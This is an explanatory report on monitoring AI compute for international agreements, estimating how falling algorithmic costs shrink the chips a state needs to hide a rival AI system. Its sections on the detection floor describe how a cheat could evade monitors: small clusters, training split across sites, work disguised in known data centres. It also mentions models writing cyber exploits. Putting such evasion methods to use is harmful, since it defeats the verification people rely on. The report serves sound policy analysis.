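# How algorithmic efficiency gains shrink the compute needed for an undeclared rival AI system

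## Undeclared AI systems and what compute monitoring can reveal

Compute monitoring means tracking the specialised chips that train and run AI models in order to learn who is building what. Researchers have proposed it as a foundation for agreements in which rival states declare their AI models to each other and open them to inspection. An undeclared system is one that a state trains or runs without disclosing it. Training an advanced system has so far taken thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a hidden project needs fewer chips each year.

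### The second model

Suppose the United States and China sign such an agreement. Each declares a model, and inspectors from the other side test it thoroughly. Even excellent tests can give a misleading result, because examining one model cannot rule out that its owner has trained another. A state could declare a middling model and keep a much stronger, undeclared one for cyber operations or weapons research.

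*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND, says inspectors have to check both that what a party declares is accurate and follows the rules, and that the party has left nothing large out. A cheating state can train a secret system on chips the other side already knows about and pass the work off as something else, or it can use chips the other side has never found. A sensible cheat picks whichever route carries the lower risk of exposure. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of catching it on that route, and excellent oversight of known data centres does little good if nobody is looking for unknown ones.

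Inspectors also have to be quick. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) points out that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few chips to run. A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and for the largest openly released models these take up about one terabyte. Anyone can copy a file of that size, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. A secret system is therefore easiest to find during training, which is also when finding it does the most good. A regime that catches the run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning", according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on the lessons of nuclear arms control.

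### Why monitors watch compute

Baker and colleagues argue that compute is less intrusive to account for than electricity, data or algorithms, the other ingredients of AI that inspectors could in principle monitor. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up almost no physical space. AI chips are bulky in large numbers and have a fairly narrow range of uses.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 facilities that fabricate the most advanced AI chips, which makes it realistic to track new chips from the factory to the data centre. They trust this more than searching for secret sites, because a state that already had the chips could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips. Older chips are harder to track because millions were already in circulation when Scher and Thiergart wrote, and they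 knew of no central record of where those chips were.

Outsiders can still make rough counts of AI chips. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), a quantity of chips with the peak processing speed of one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates sales from company revenue, reported prices and analysts' production figures. It puts Huawei's 2025 output at 530,000 H100e, with a range of 450,000 to 620,000. Such estimates are good enough to show how large a country's stock is, but the range for this one manufacturer in one year spans 170,000 H100e.

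Large clusters can be detected by their power use. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the biggest site the research organisation tracks, in New Carlisle, Indiana, can draw about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Nearly all of the site's power turns into heat, and cooling equipment usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how analysts look in satellite images for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, then estimate a site's power from the type of cooling and the number and size of the fans. The method also works on a rival's territory. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100e and 170 MW, based partly on such images.

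Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent, and warns that sites below 100 MW are easy to overlook. The 46 percent is not a detection rate, because Epoch AI works mostly from public sources, concentrates on large and recent sites, and does not search for hidden ones. An intelligence agency using this method would have better sources but a more difficult opponent. It would probably also tend to miss small sites, and a hidden project has good reason to be small.

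Another advantage of compute is that a developer can work out how much a model's training will use before the model exists, because the plan for the training run fixes how many chips will run and for how long. Current European Union rules rely on this. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models let companies report an estimate based on expected values if they believe it is accurate to within 30 percent. No comparable calculation predicts a model's abilities nearly as precisely.

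### Converting chips into training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation. The European Commission gives the standard conversion from hardware:

$$C = N \times H \times U \times L$$

$N$ is the number of chips, $H$ the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, $U$ the utilisation (the share of that peak which the chips achieve in practice) and $L$ the length of the run in seconds. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, and a year has about $3.15 \times 10^{7}$ seconds. A cluster of 1,000 H100e that runs for a year at 40 percent utilisation therefore performs

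$$1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

For comparison, Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model in 2024 with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, three times as much. One of the Commission's worked examples is a billion-parameter language model that took 370,000 H100-hours to train. That is $6.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP at 50 percent utilisation, and 1,000 chips would finish the training in just over two weeks.

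A thousand H100e is a small cluster by current standards. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100e in early 2026, so the example uses less than 1/15,000 of it. At the Horinger site's ratio of power to compute, the cluster would need about 2 MW, and Epoch AI starts to lose track of data centres below about 100 MW.

In the formula, chips and time are interchangeable. Running 1,000 chips for a year does the same work as running 4,000 for three months, so a cheat willing to wait can keep the cluster small. But a run that lasts for years ends with a model built on old methods.

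For many language models, developers can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, then by six. Inspectors can compare this estimate with the result of the hardware formula when a model is declared, and ask about any discrepancy. They don't know the parameter count or training data of an undeclared system, so they can use only the hardware formula.

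Differences in number format and in what counts as training can make a compute estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI defines the H100e by the chip's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed, and believes that most leading training runs now use 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format, so the cluster in the example might reach $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic if utilisation held up. Anyone who combines an H100e count from one source with a FLOP figure from another should check which speed each is based on. The Commission also leaves exploratory experiments out of its count if their only product is knowledge. A hidden project still has to run its experiments somewhere, and it needs to hide those chips as much as the ones it uses for the final run.

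### The threshold and the detection floor

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, or the size of chip cluster, above which an agreement's rules apply. The detection floor is the largest amount of undeclared compute that monitoring would probably miss. Negotiators can set the threshold at any figure, but that doesn't change the detection floor, which depends on inspectors, satellites, chip records and informants. If a treaty bans undeclared runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitors would probably miss anything under $10^{25}$, then a run of $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP is illegal but fairly safe to attempt. Lowering the threshold further would widen the range of runs that are banned but would probably go undetected.

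Daley separates the technical question of what monitors can detect from the political question of what they must detect. His test case is a US–China agreement under which each side declares in advance any training run above a set amount of compute. He asks how large an undeclared run the monitors must be able to detect under that threshold, with what probability and how fast. Engineers can supply the detection rates, but how much remaining risk is tolerable is a political judgement. As a precedent, Daley cites the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven, though no seismologist had derived either number. The definition of the detection floor includes the word "probably", so the floor means little until someone makes the same kind of judgement and attaches a probability to it. Baker and colleagues mention 90 percent confidence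 as a level that a verifying party might accept.

Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to "large-scale" compute, meaning what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. They chose that scope partly because monitoring smaller users would be intrusive, and partly because verification methods often rest on random samples and approximations, in which a small violation looks like noise. Small violations can add up, however. A state might combine compute diverted from known data centres with compute from hidden ones, keeping each part below what monitors would notice. To allow for this, Baker and colleagues suggest a safety margin, such as setting the limit for each check at half the amount that matters overall. Distance between sites is also less of an obstacle than it once was. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could spread one training run across many separate data centres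 at a cost it would accept. The detection floor therefore has to refer to the total compute a party could hide, which is more than it could hide at any single site.

### Better algorithms and better chips

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, because the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time. Researchers find network designs that learn more from each example, training procedures that waste fewer operations, and cleaner or better-chosen data. Each lets a developer reach the same capability with fewer FLOP, and the savings multiply. Scher and Thiergart use a rate of about 3× a year, from research published in 2024. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 two years later. Barnett cites estimates from 3× to 60× a year, a range wide enough to change any conclusion that depends on the rate. He points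 out that a run under the threshold can now produce a model the threshold was supposed to prevent, and that clusters too small for anyone to monitor become large enough to matter.

Chips are improving separately from algorithms, and more slowly. Scher and Thiergart estimate that operations per dollar improve by about 1.3× a year. Cheaper or faster chips don't change the number of FLOP a given capability requires, only the money, power and floor space needed to perform them. Over two years at these rates, the compute for a fixed capability falls ninefold and its cost falls about fifteenfold. Chip progress also affects what monitors can see. The Horinger site has 18 percent of the power capacity of Colossus 2, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, but only 7 percent of its computing capacity according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. A state with chips like those in Colossus 2 could therefore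 run about two and a half times as much compute on the same power. Algorithmic progress belongs in an estimate of how much compute a hidden system needs, while chip progress belongs in an estimate of how much compute a state can hide. Including chip progress in both would count it twice.

### The steps of an estimate

Estimating when a hidden rival system slips out of view takes six steps, in this order:

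1. Target. Choose the capability that the undeclared system must match, and find the training compute of the model that first reached it.
2. Rate. Estimate the catch-up rate, the factor by which the least training compute needed for an already achieved capability falls each year.
3. Correction. Adjust that rate for a small secret project, which has fewer researchers and fewer chips for experiments than the whole field whose progress the published rates describe.
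4. Distillation. Account for what the project saves by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, such as a declared model.
5. Detection floor. Estimate how much undeclared compute monitors would probably miss, and convert it into FLOP over the time that the project has.
6. Date. Find when the falling requirement drops below the detection floor.

This rough illustration assumes a target of $10^{26}$ FLOP and a detection floor of 1,000 H100e for one year, and it omits the third and fourth steps. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the compute requirement falls to the floor a little under two years after the original model appeared, and the hidden run then takes another year to finish. At 60× a year, the requirement reaches the floor in six months. A detection floor ten times lower would delay that point by about two years at the slower rate and just under seven months at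 the faster one.

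## Deciding what the undeclared system must match

The compute a hidden system needs depends on its purpose, so an estimate starts with deciding what the system is for. The date when a given amount of compute becomes enough can shift by years depending on that choice. Suppose the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Choosing a target that took three times as much compute to train then delays that date by one year, and choosing one that took 30 times as much delays it by about three.

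### Three candidate targets

The simplest target is an equal score on a capability index, such as Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single number. Researchers have scores for many models, so they can track how the compute needed for a given score falls over time. But two models with similar scores can differ in how well they do the job a state cares about. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives September 2026 scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 was ahead by 167 to 164. An undeclared system built for only one job could do it well and still score poorly on the index.

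Analysts can instead ask what it takes to be good enough at one task, such as AI research or breaking into computer networks. This is closer to what a rival fears, though somebody has to build a test for the task and decide what score is enough. It can also greatly lower the compute requirement. AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about $10^{20}$ FLOP, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025). That is about a thousandth of what OpenAI used in the same year for its language model GPT-3. Tools similar to AlphaFold could help someone design a biological weapon.

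The hardest target to reach is parity with a declared model that keeps improving. The significance of reaching it depends on which state's model is used for comparison. A hidden system stronger than the state's own declared model makes the inspection results misleading, even if the rival has a better model. If the hidden system equals the rival's best model, it also changes the balance between the two states.

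### Cheaper training also helps the leader

Pilz and colleagues separate two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that a fixed level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, because chips got cheaper and algorithms improved. The performance effect is that a fixed budget buys better performance each year. The actor with the most compute benefits from this too, so by the time a smaller actor reaches the leader's old level, the leader has usually advanced further.

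Suppose the declared model took $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year for everyone, and a hidden project can use $10^{25}$ FLOP on a training run. The table gives the FLOP the project needs to match the declared model under three assumptions about what the declaring party does next.

| Years later | Declared model frozen | New model each year, same compute | New model each year, 5× the compute |
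|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 1 | $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 2 | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{27}$ |
| 3 | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.0 \times 10^{26}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{28}$ |

The project catches up with a frozen model after 2.1 years. If the owner instead rebuilds the model each year with the same compute and the latest methods, the project stays 2.1 years behind, because it always has a tenth of the compute it needs. At an efficiency gain of 60× a year, the top of the range Barnett cites, the same tenfold gap in compute would be a lag of less than seven months. Faster algorithmic progress therefore shortens the leader's head start even without narrowing the gap in compute.

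The 5× column follows Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training compute for frontier language models has grown each year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 4× to 6×. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the column probably overstates how fast the target rises, because the largest training runs don't always produce the best models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6× a year.

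An agreement can determine which column applies. If it caps the size of declared training runs, the middle column roughly applies. If it halts all declared training while algorithmic research continues, the first column applies, where a cheat gains the most.

The calculation assumes, as Pilz and colleagues do in their basic model, that everyone gets new methods at the same time and uses only models they have trained themselves. A leader can widen the gap by keeping its best methods secret, and it closes the gap immediately if it publishes its model's weights.

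The performance gap between a leading system and its rivals can also stop mattering. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement has had little practical value. Heim and Pilz note in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that smaller actors can catch up when leaders approach a performance ceiling like this. But in direct contests such as financial trading, a slightly better model can take most of the winnings. Parity with the leading system is therefore a sensible target for direct contests, but not for tasks with a ceiling.

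### Levels that are dangerous whoever leads

A lead helps with defence only if the stronger model can be used to prevent or repair harm done with the weaker one. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this is always possible. For example, if someone designs a toxic agent with a mediocre protein model, even a much better model may not find a cure quickly. If the concern is this kind of attack, the target should be the fixed level of ability needed for it, however far ahead the declared model is.

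Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese model with openly released weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. The defenders had already found and fixed these flaws, so a smarter defensive model would have helped only if it got the fixes to users sooner.

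A state doesn't need to train its own system if an open-weight model it can download, such as GLM 5.3, already has the cyber capability it wants. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six to seven months in cyber capability, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Monitoring training compute can't detect a state that gets the capability this way, because the state does no training.

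The ability to automate AI research is another fixed level worth treating separately. Barnett counts models with this ability as catastrophically dangerous even if they can do no direct harm, because running them could drive rapid algorithmic progress. A hidden project that got one could improve its training methods faster than any published rate suggests, so a forecast based on such a rate would underestimate its progress.

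The lowest fixed level that would be dangerous is a sensible starting point for an agreement meant to prevent serious harm, and it usually gives the earliest date. Parity is the better target when the harm comes specifically from being ahead.

### How much compute the declared model took

Once a target is chosen, inspectors need to know the training compute of the model that first reached it. If they have access to the developer's records, they can calculate it from the number of chips, training time and utilisation, or from parameter and token counts. Outsiders often have neither set of figures, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve between compute and score using models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the new model's score. It takes the median of these estimates. In tests on models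 with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, because their scores depend heavily on how much compute they use at run time.

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates "confident" if it expects them to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" within a factor of 10 and "speculative" within a factor of 30. At a catch-up rate of 3× a year, errors that large would shift the final date by about one, two and three years, respectively. A declaration backed by training logs would remove most of that uncertainty.

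Reinforcement learning is easy to leave out. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Epoch AI says that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times more compute for pre-training than for everything that came after it. New reasoning techniques then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by spending $20 million on pre-training and the same $2 million on later training.

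Developers then rapidly increased the compute used in this later stage, by one estimate that Epoch AI cites, tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that began at one percent of pre-training compute would equal pre-training in eight months. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. An inspector who counted only pre-training would assign them all the same compute, despite large differences in ability.

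The hardware formula still works for reinforcement learning, but each stage needs its own utilisation figure. Chips usually reach a lower share of their peak speed when a model is generating attempts token by token. Suppose a developer uses 50,000 H100s for 60 days of pre-training at 30 percent utilisation, then for 60 days of reinforcement learning at 10 percent:

$$5 \times 10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 5.18 \times 10^{6} \times (0.3 + 0.1) \approx 1.0 \times 10^{26}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

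Leaving out reinforcement learning would give $7.8 \times 10^{25}$, and applying 30 percent to all 120 days would give $1.6 \times 10^{26}$.

### The largest known runs

These are some of Epoch AI's estimates for large models up to mid-2025:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Precision of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | Low |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | $6.4 \times 10^{25}$ | Low |
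| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ | Speculative |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | High |

In mid-2026 Epoch AI listed xAI's Grok 4, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, as the largest known training run. Developers now have the hardware for much larger ones. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the Texas site's capacity at about 1,019,000 H100 equivalents. If OpenAI used all of it for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, the run would use nearly $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP. This is a ceiling on what the site can do in that time, and isn't evidence that OpenAI has done such a run.

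Some of the best recent models took far less compute. In a December 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) drew attention to Anthropic's disclosure that its frontier models mostly used no more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, including reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov, another forum user, replied that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. backslashN called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on compute, which seems right for any target that the smaller Claude models meet. An analyst who assumed $10^{27}$ FLOP for such a target would have to bring the date forward by about two years at a catch-up rate of 3× per year.

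The estimate should be based on the smallest run known to have reached the target, which may be much smaller than the largest run of its time. If a $10^{26}$ FLOP model already has the capability, using Grok 4's compute instead would make a hidden project look almost a year and a half further away than it is.

### Running one copy or a million

Running the hidden system also takes compute. A language model performs roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter it uses on that token. A model with 200 billion active parameters therefore needs about $4 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per token. An H100 running the model at 10 percent of its peak speed could process about 250 tokens a second, enough for ten copies at 25 tokens a second each. A copy here is one working agent, and many copies can share one set of weights in memory. The weights may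 not fit on a single chip, however. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least 13 of them.

By this arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100e could run about 10,000 copies, which is probably enough to write cyber attacks or advise a small group of leaders. A system that makes decisions across a whole state, reads every intelligence report and answers officials in every ministry might need a million copies. That would take 100,000 H100e, more than Huawei's entire Horinger site has. Monitors would have a much better chance of noticing a cluster that large, although a state could disguise the work as ordinary AI use in data centres inspectors already know about.

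Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI could use 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, enough for about 17 million such copies. Smaller models allow many more copies. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that at most nearly two billion agents could soon exist worldwide if they run on cheap models.

The compute needed to run a system of fixed ability also falls over time. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running models with equal benchmark scores between April 2024 and late 2025, and found that the price fell 5× to 10× a year. To isolate algorithmic gains, they looked only at open-weight models, because competition should keep their prices close to cost, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. This left a gain of about 3× a year. At that rate, the million copies would need only about 11,000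 H100e after two years. The rate varies widely, though. On one science benchmark, overall prices fell 31× a year for the highest-scoring group of models and only 1.7× for the lowest.

Chip counts are also an imperfect guide to how many copies a state can run. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew nearly twice as much as 8-bit computing power. Monitors who estimate copies from peak chip speed alone may therefore underestimate how many a cluster of new chips can run.

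### Longer reasoning in place of training

A developer can often get a better answer from the same model by letting it reason for longer. This lets a hidden project use less compute for training and more at run time.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of how much extra reinforcement learning would match a given increase in run-time compute. Ord used a chart OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more run-time compute raised the score from around 20 to around 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ord concludes that it would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match 100 times more run-time compute. Epoch AI agrees that longer reasoning is often the more efficient way to improve performance on tasks a model can already do,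 but it doubts the 10,000 figure because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axis, and because reinforcement learning methods have probably improved since.

Using less compute in training and more per task suits a small secret project much better than a company with hundreds of millions of users. Suppose the project trains its model with $10^{25}$ FLOP instead of $10^{26}$, and makes up the difference by letting the model use a million tokens per task instead of 100,000. This tenfold exchange rate is only an assumption. With 200 billion active parameters, each task takes an extra $3.6 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, so the project would have to perform 250 million tasks before the extra compute cancelled the saving in training. That would take a cluster of 1,000 H100e more than 30 years, at about eight million tasks a year. Companies that expect heavy use have good reason to train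 for longer, so their training runs may overstate the compute a hidden project needs.

The substitution has limits. Reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before, however much run-time compute they used, and Epoch AI thinks very small models probably can't be strong general agents no matter how developers train them. Reasoning for ten times as long also slows a system's response, which could be fatal in a fast-moving cyber conflict. Barnett adds that if dangerous results require enough run-time compute, they may be feasible only on large clusters that are already monitored.

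The compute needed at run time is also falling. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for a similar score, though each token cost more.

A target should specify both the score the system must reach and the run-time compute it may use. Inspectors could test the declared model at 100,000 tokens per task, then at a million and at ten million. If a smaller model using a million tokens matches the declared model's score at 100,000, the smaller model's training compute is the figure to use for a hidden project that has enough compute for the longer runs.

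## Measuring how fast the required compute falls

Once inspectors know how much compute a capability first required, they need to know how quickly that amount falls. Researchers have measured this in two main ways, and their central estimates span roughly the 3× to 60× a year that Barnett cites. The intervals around those estimates are even wider.

### Why a follower needs the catch-up rate

People use "algorithmic progress" to mean both the catch-up rate and frontier progress, the yearly gain in the best achievable capability that comes from better methods rather than more compute. A state that builds a hidden system to match a declared model is trying to reproduce an existing capability, so the catch-up rate determines how many chips it has to hide.

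The catch-up rate is also easier to observe than frontier progress. An analyst with a release date, a score and a compute estimate for each model can see which model reached a given score with the least compute. To measure how much new methods advanced the frontier between 2023 and 2025, an analyst would have to know how good a model built with 2023 methods and 2025 amounts of compute would have been. Nobody trained that model, so researchers usually approximate its performance by training small models with the old methods and extrapolating.

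Aaron Scher, who wrote the report on verification mechanisms with Thiergart, drew this distinction in a December 2025 analysis. He expected the two rates to differ but was unsure by how much. Unlike the leader, a follower knows that the capability is possible, may know roughly how the leader achieved it, and can train on text written by stronger models. But if extra compute brings less and less improvement at the frontier, a better method there can improve a model as much as an enormous amount of extra compute would.

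### Fitting a line through the cheapest models

Scher used the more direct of the two methods, which looks for ever cheaper ways to reach the same score:

1. Gather models with a known release date, a score on a capability index and an estimate of training compute.
2. Choose a score, such as 30, and keep every model that reaches it.
3. Go through those models in order of release and keep only the ones that used less compute than any model before them.
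4. Plot the logarithm of their compute against their release dates and fit a straight line.
5. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

If the line falls by $s$ powers of ten a year, the catch-up rate is $10^{s}$ and the required compute halves every $3.6/s$ months. Scher's data include five models at a score of 30, from December 2024 to September 2025. Their line falls by 1.22 powers of ten a year, so the catch-up rate is about 17× and the required compute halves every three months.

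He took compute estimates from Epoch AI, kept only those it labels confident or likely, and corrected several that he thought were wrong. The scores came from the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which at the time averaged ten tests. These are the rates he found at each level:

| Score to reach | Models on the line | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16× |
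| 10 | 3 | 70× |
| 15 | 6 | 11× |
| 20 | 8 | 9× |
| 25 | 7 | 210× |
| 30 | 5 | 17× |
| 35 | 5 | 26× |
| 40 | 6 | 16× |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 2 | 2× |
| 55 | 2 | 11× |
| 60 | 2 | 6× |

The median is 16×. Scher also averaged the slopes using weights he chose by judgement, with no weight for the top three levels, and got 57×, which he rounds to 60×. That average depends heavily on the level at 45, without which the same weights give about 25×. The line at 45 starts with Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with about a tenth of the compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, which is too large a drop to come from a week of progress in training methods.

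The lowest levels have a different flaw. GPT-4, which scores 21.5, is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from before 2023 lack either a score or a compute estimate. The line for a score of 5 therefore starts from a model that scored well above 5, which makes the fall in required compute look steeper than it was.

Scher tested how much his results depended on any single model by removing the models one at a time and refitting each line. The line at 10 was too unstable to use, since its rate ranged from barely above 1× to ten million×. But the lines at 5, 15, 20 and 30 stayed between 8× and 33× whichever model he removed. This consistency is probably the best evidence in his analysis, and it suggests a rate well above 3× for the models he looked at.

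After considering other research too, he raised his own estimate from 3× a year to 20×, with an 80 percent interval of 2× to 200×.

A few weeks earlier, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) had tried nearly the same method with a different capability index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They found rates from 2× to 400×, with a median of 10×. They considered the result unreliable, so they put it in an appendix with an example of how the method can fail. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4. The two perform similarly, but GPT-5 took about a fifth of the compute. Naively compounding that gain over twelve months gives an improvement of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million times, per year.

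### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind and co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, criticised Scher's analysis in an online exchange. He first argued that the result depended on two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. In his view, their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. He suggested estimating one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

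Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell from 57× to 44×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong, but he still thought dropping two models had changed the average a lot, so he preferred the median.

His distinction is still useful for estimating a hidden project's compute. An estimate that starts from the smallest run known to have reached the target already excludes the waste in a run like Grok 3's. Applying a rate of decline that includes eliminating that waste would count the same reduction twice.

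Shah also thought the method could not be trusted because its results ranged from about 1× to many thousands. Scher replied that he didn't trust the exact number either, which was why his interval spanned a factor of 100. But he said that even the low results were mostly above 3×.

Scher and Shah disagreed more about reasoning models. Scher scored each model at its highest reasoning effort, and newer models reason for longer. Shah objected that some of the compute apparently saved in training had moved to run time. Scher answered that better reasoning is algorithmic progress like any other, and that run-time costs are usually too small to matter for catastrophic risk. He cited research in which a language model developed working cyber exploits for about $24 each. Shah thought that today's models were still far from catastrophic capabilities, and that run-time costs do matter for the hardest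 useful tasks. For a hidden project, Scher seems right if the system has only a few valuable tasks to do, but run-time costs would probably matter if it had to run at scale.

By the end their views were close. Shah agreed that 3× was too low for catch-up progress. He called 16× to 26× a reasonable, if maybe slightly high, estimate of how fast the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls, but he thought true catch-up progress was slower than benchmark scores suggest.

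### Two Qwen models compared

As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, both near the frontier of compute efficiency when they came out. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months later, has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3.3 billion of them on any token, and its training data came to about 36 trillion tokens. Six operations per active parameter per token, plus 10 percent for later training, gives

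$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \times 1.1 \approx 8.6 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

for the older model and

$$6 \times (3.3 \times 10^{9}) \times (36 \times 10^{12}) \times 1.1 \approx 7.8 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

for the newer one. The newer model used an eleventh of the compute and scored higher. An elevenfold fall in seven and a half months is $11^{12/7.5}$, or about 46× a year. At 16× a year it would have taken ten months, and at 3× more than two years.

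The newer model reasons before it answers, so some of its advantage comes from run-time compute. It generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. But it performs far fewer operations per token. Assuming two operations per active parameter for each token, it still needed only about a third as many operations in total. A hidden project would have saved compute in both training and use.

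However, the newer model was partly a product of distillation. After pre-training, Alibaba trained the smaller Qwen3 models, including this one, on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models, according to its technical report. The calculation leaves out the compute used to train those larger models. Scher also compared the two models before distillation and found them very close in ability, so distillation from the larger Qwen3 models can't explain the whole elevenfold saving. But the pre-training data also included text written by earlier Qwen models, so a project without access to any strong model might not have achieved the same saving.

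### Estimating the rate with a statistical model

The other method takes an equation that relates performance to compute and time, and fits it to data on many models at once. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used this method on about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. It measured performance by loss, a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text, on collections of Wikipedia and newspaper articles.

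They began with a known scaling law, which links a model's loss $L$ to its number of parameters $N$ and its number of training tokens $D$:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can get below, and the other letters are constants. They then assumed that better methods make each parameter and each token count for more every year, by a steady percentage. A model from year $Y$ behaves as if it had

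$$N_{\text{eff}} = N e^{a(Y - Y_0)} \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{eff}} = D e^{d(Y - Y_0)}$$

parameters and tokens, where $Y_0$ is a reference year and $a$ and $d$ are the growth rates to be found. Training compute is proportional to $N \times D$, so the compute needed for a given loss halves every $\ln 2 / (a + d)$ years.

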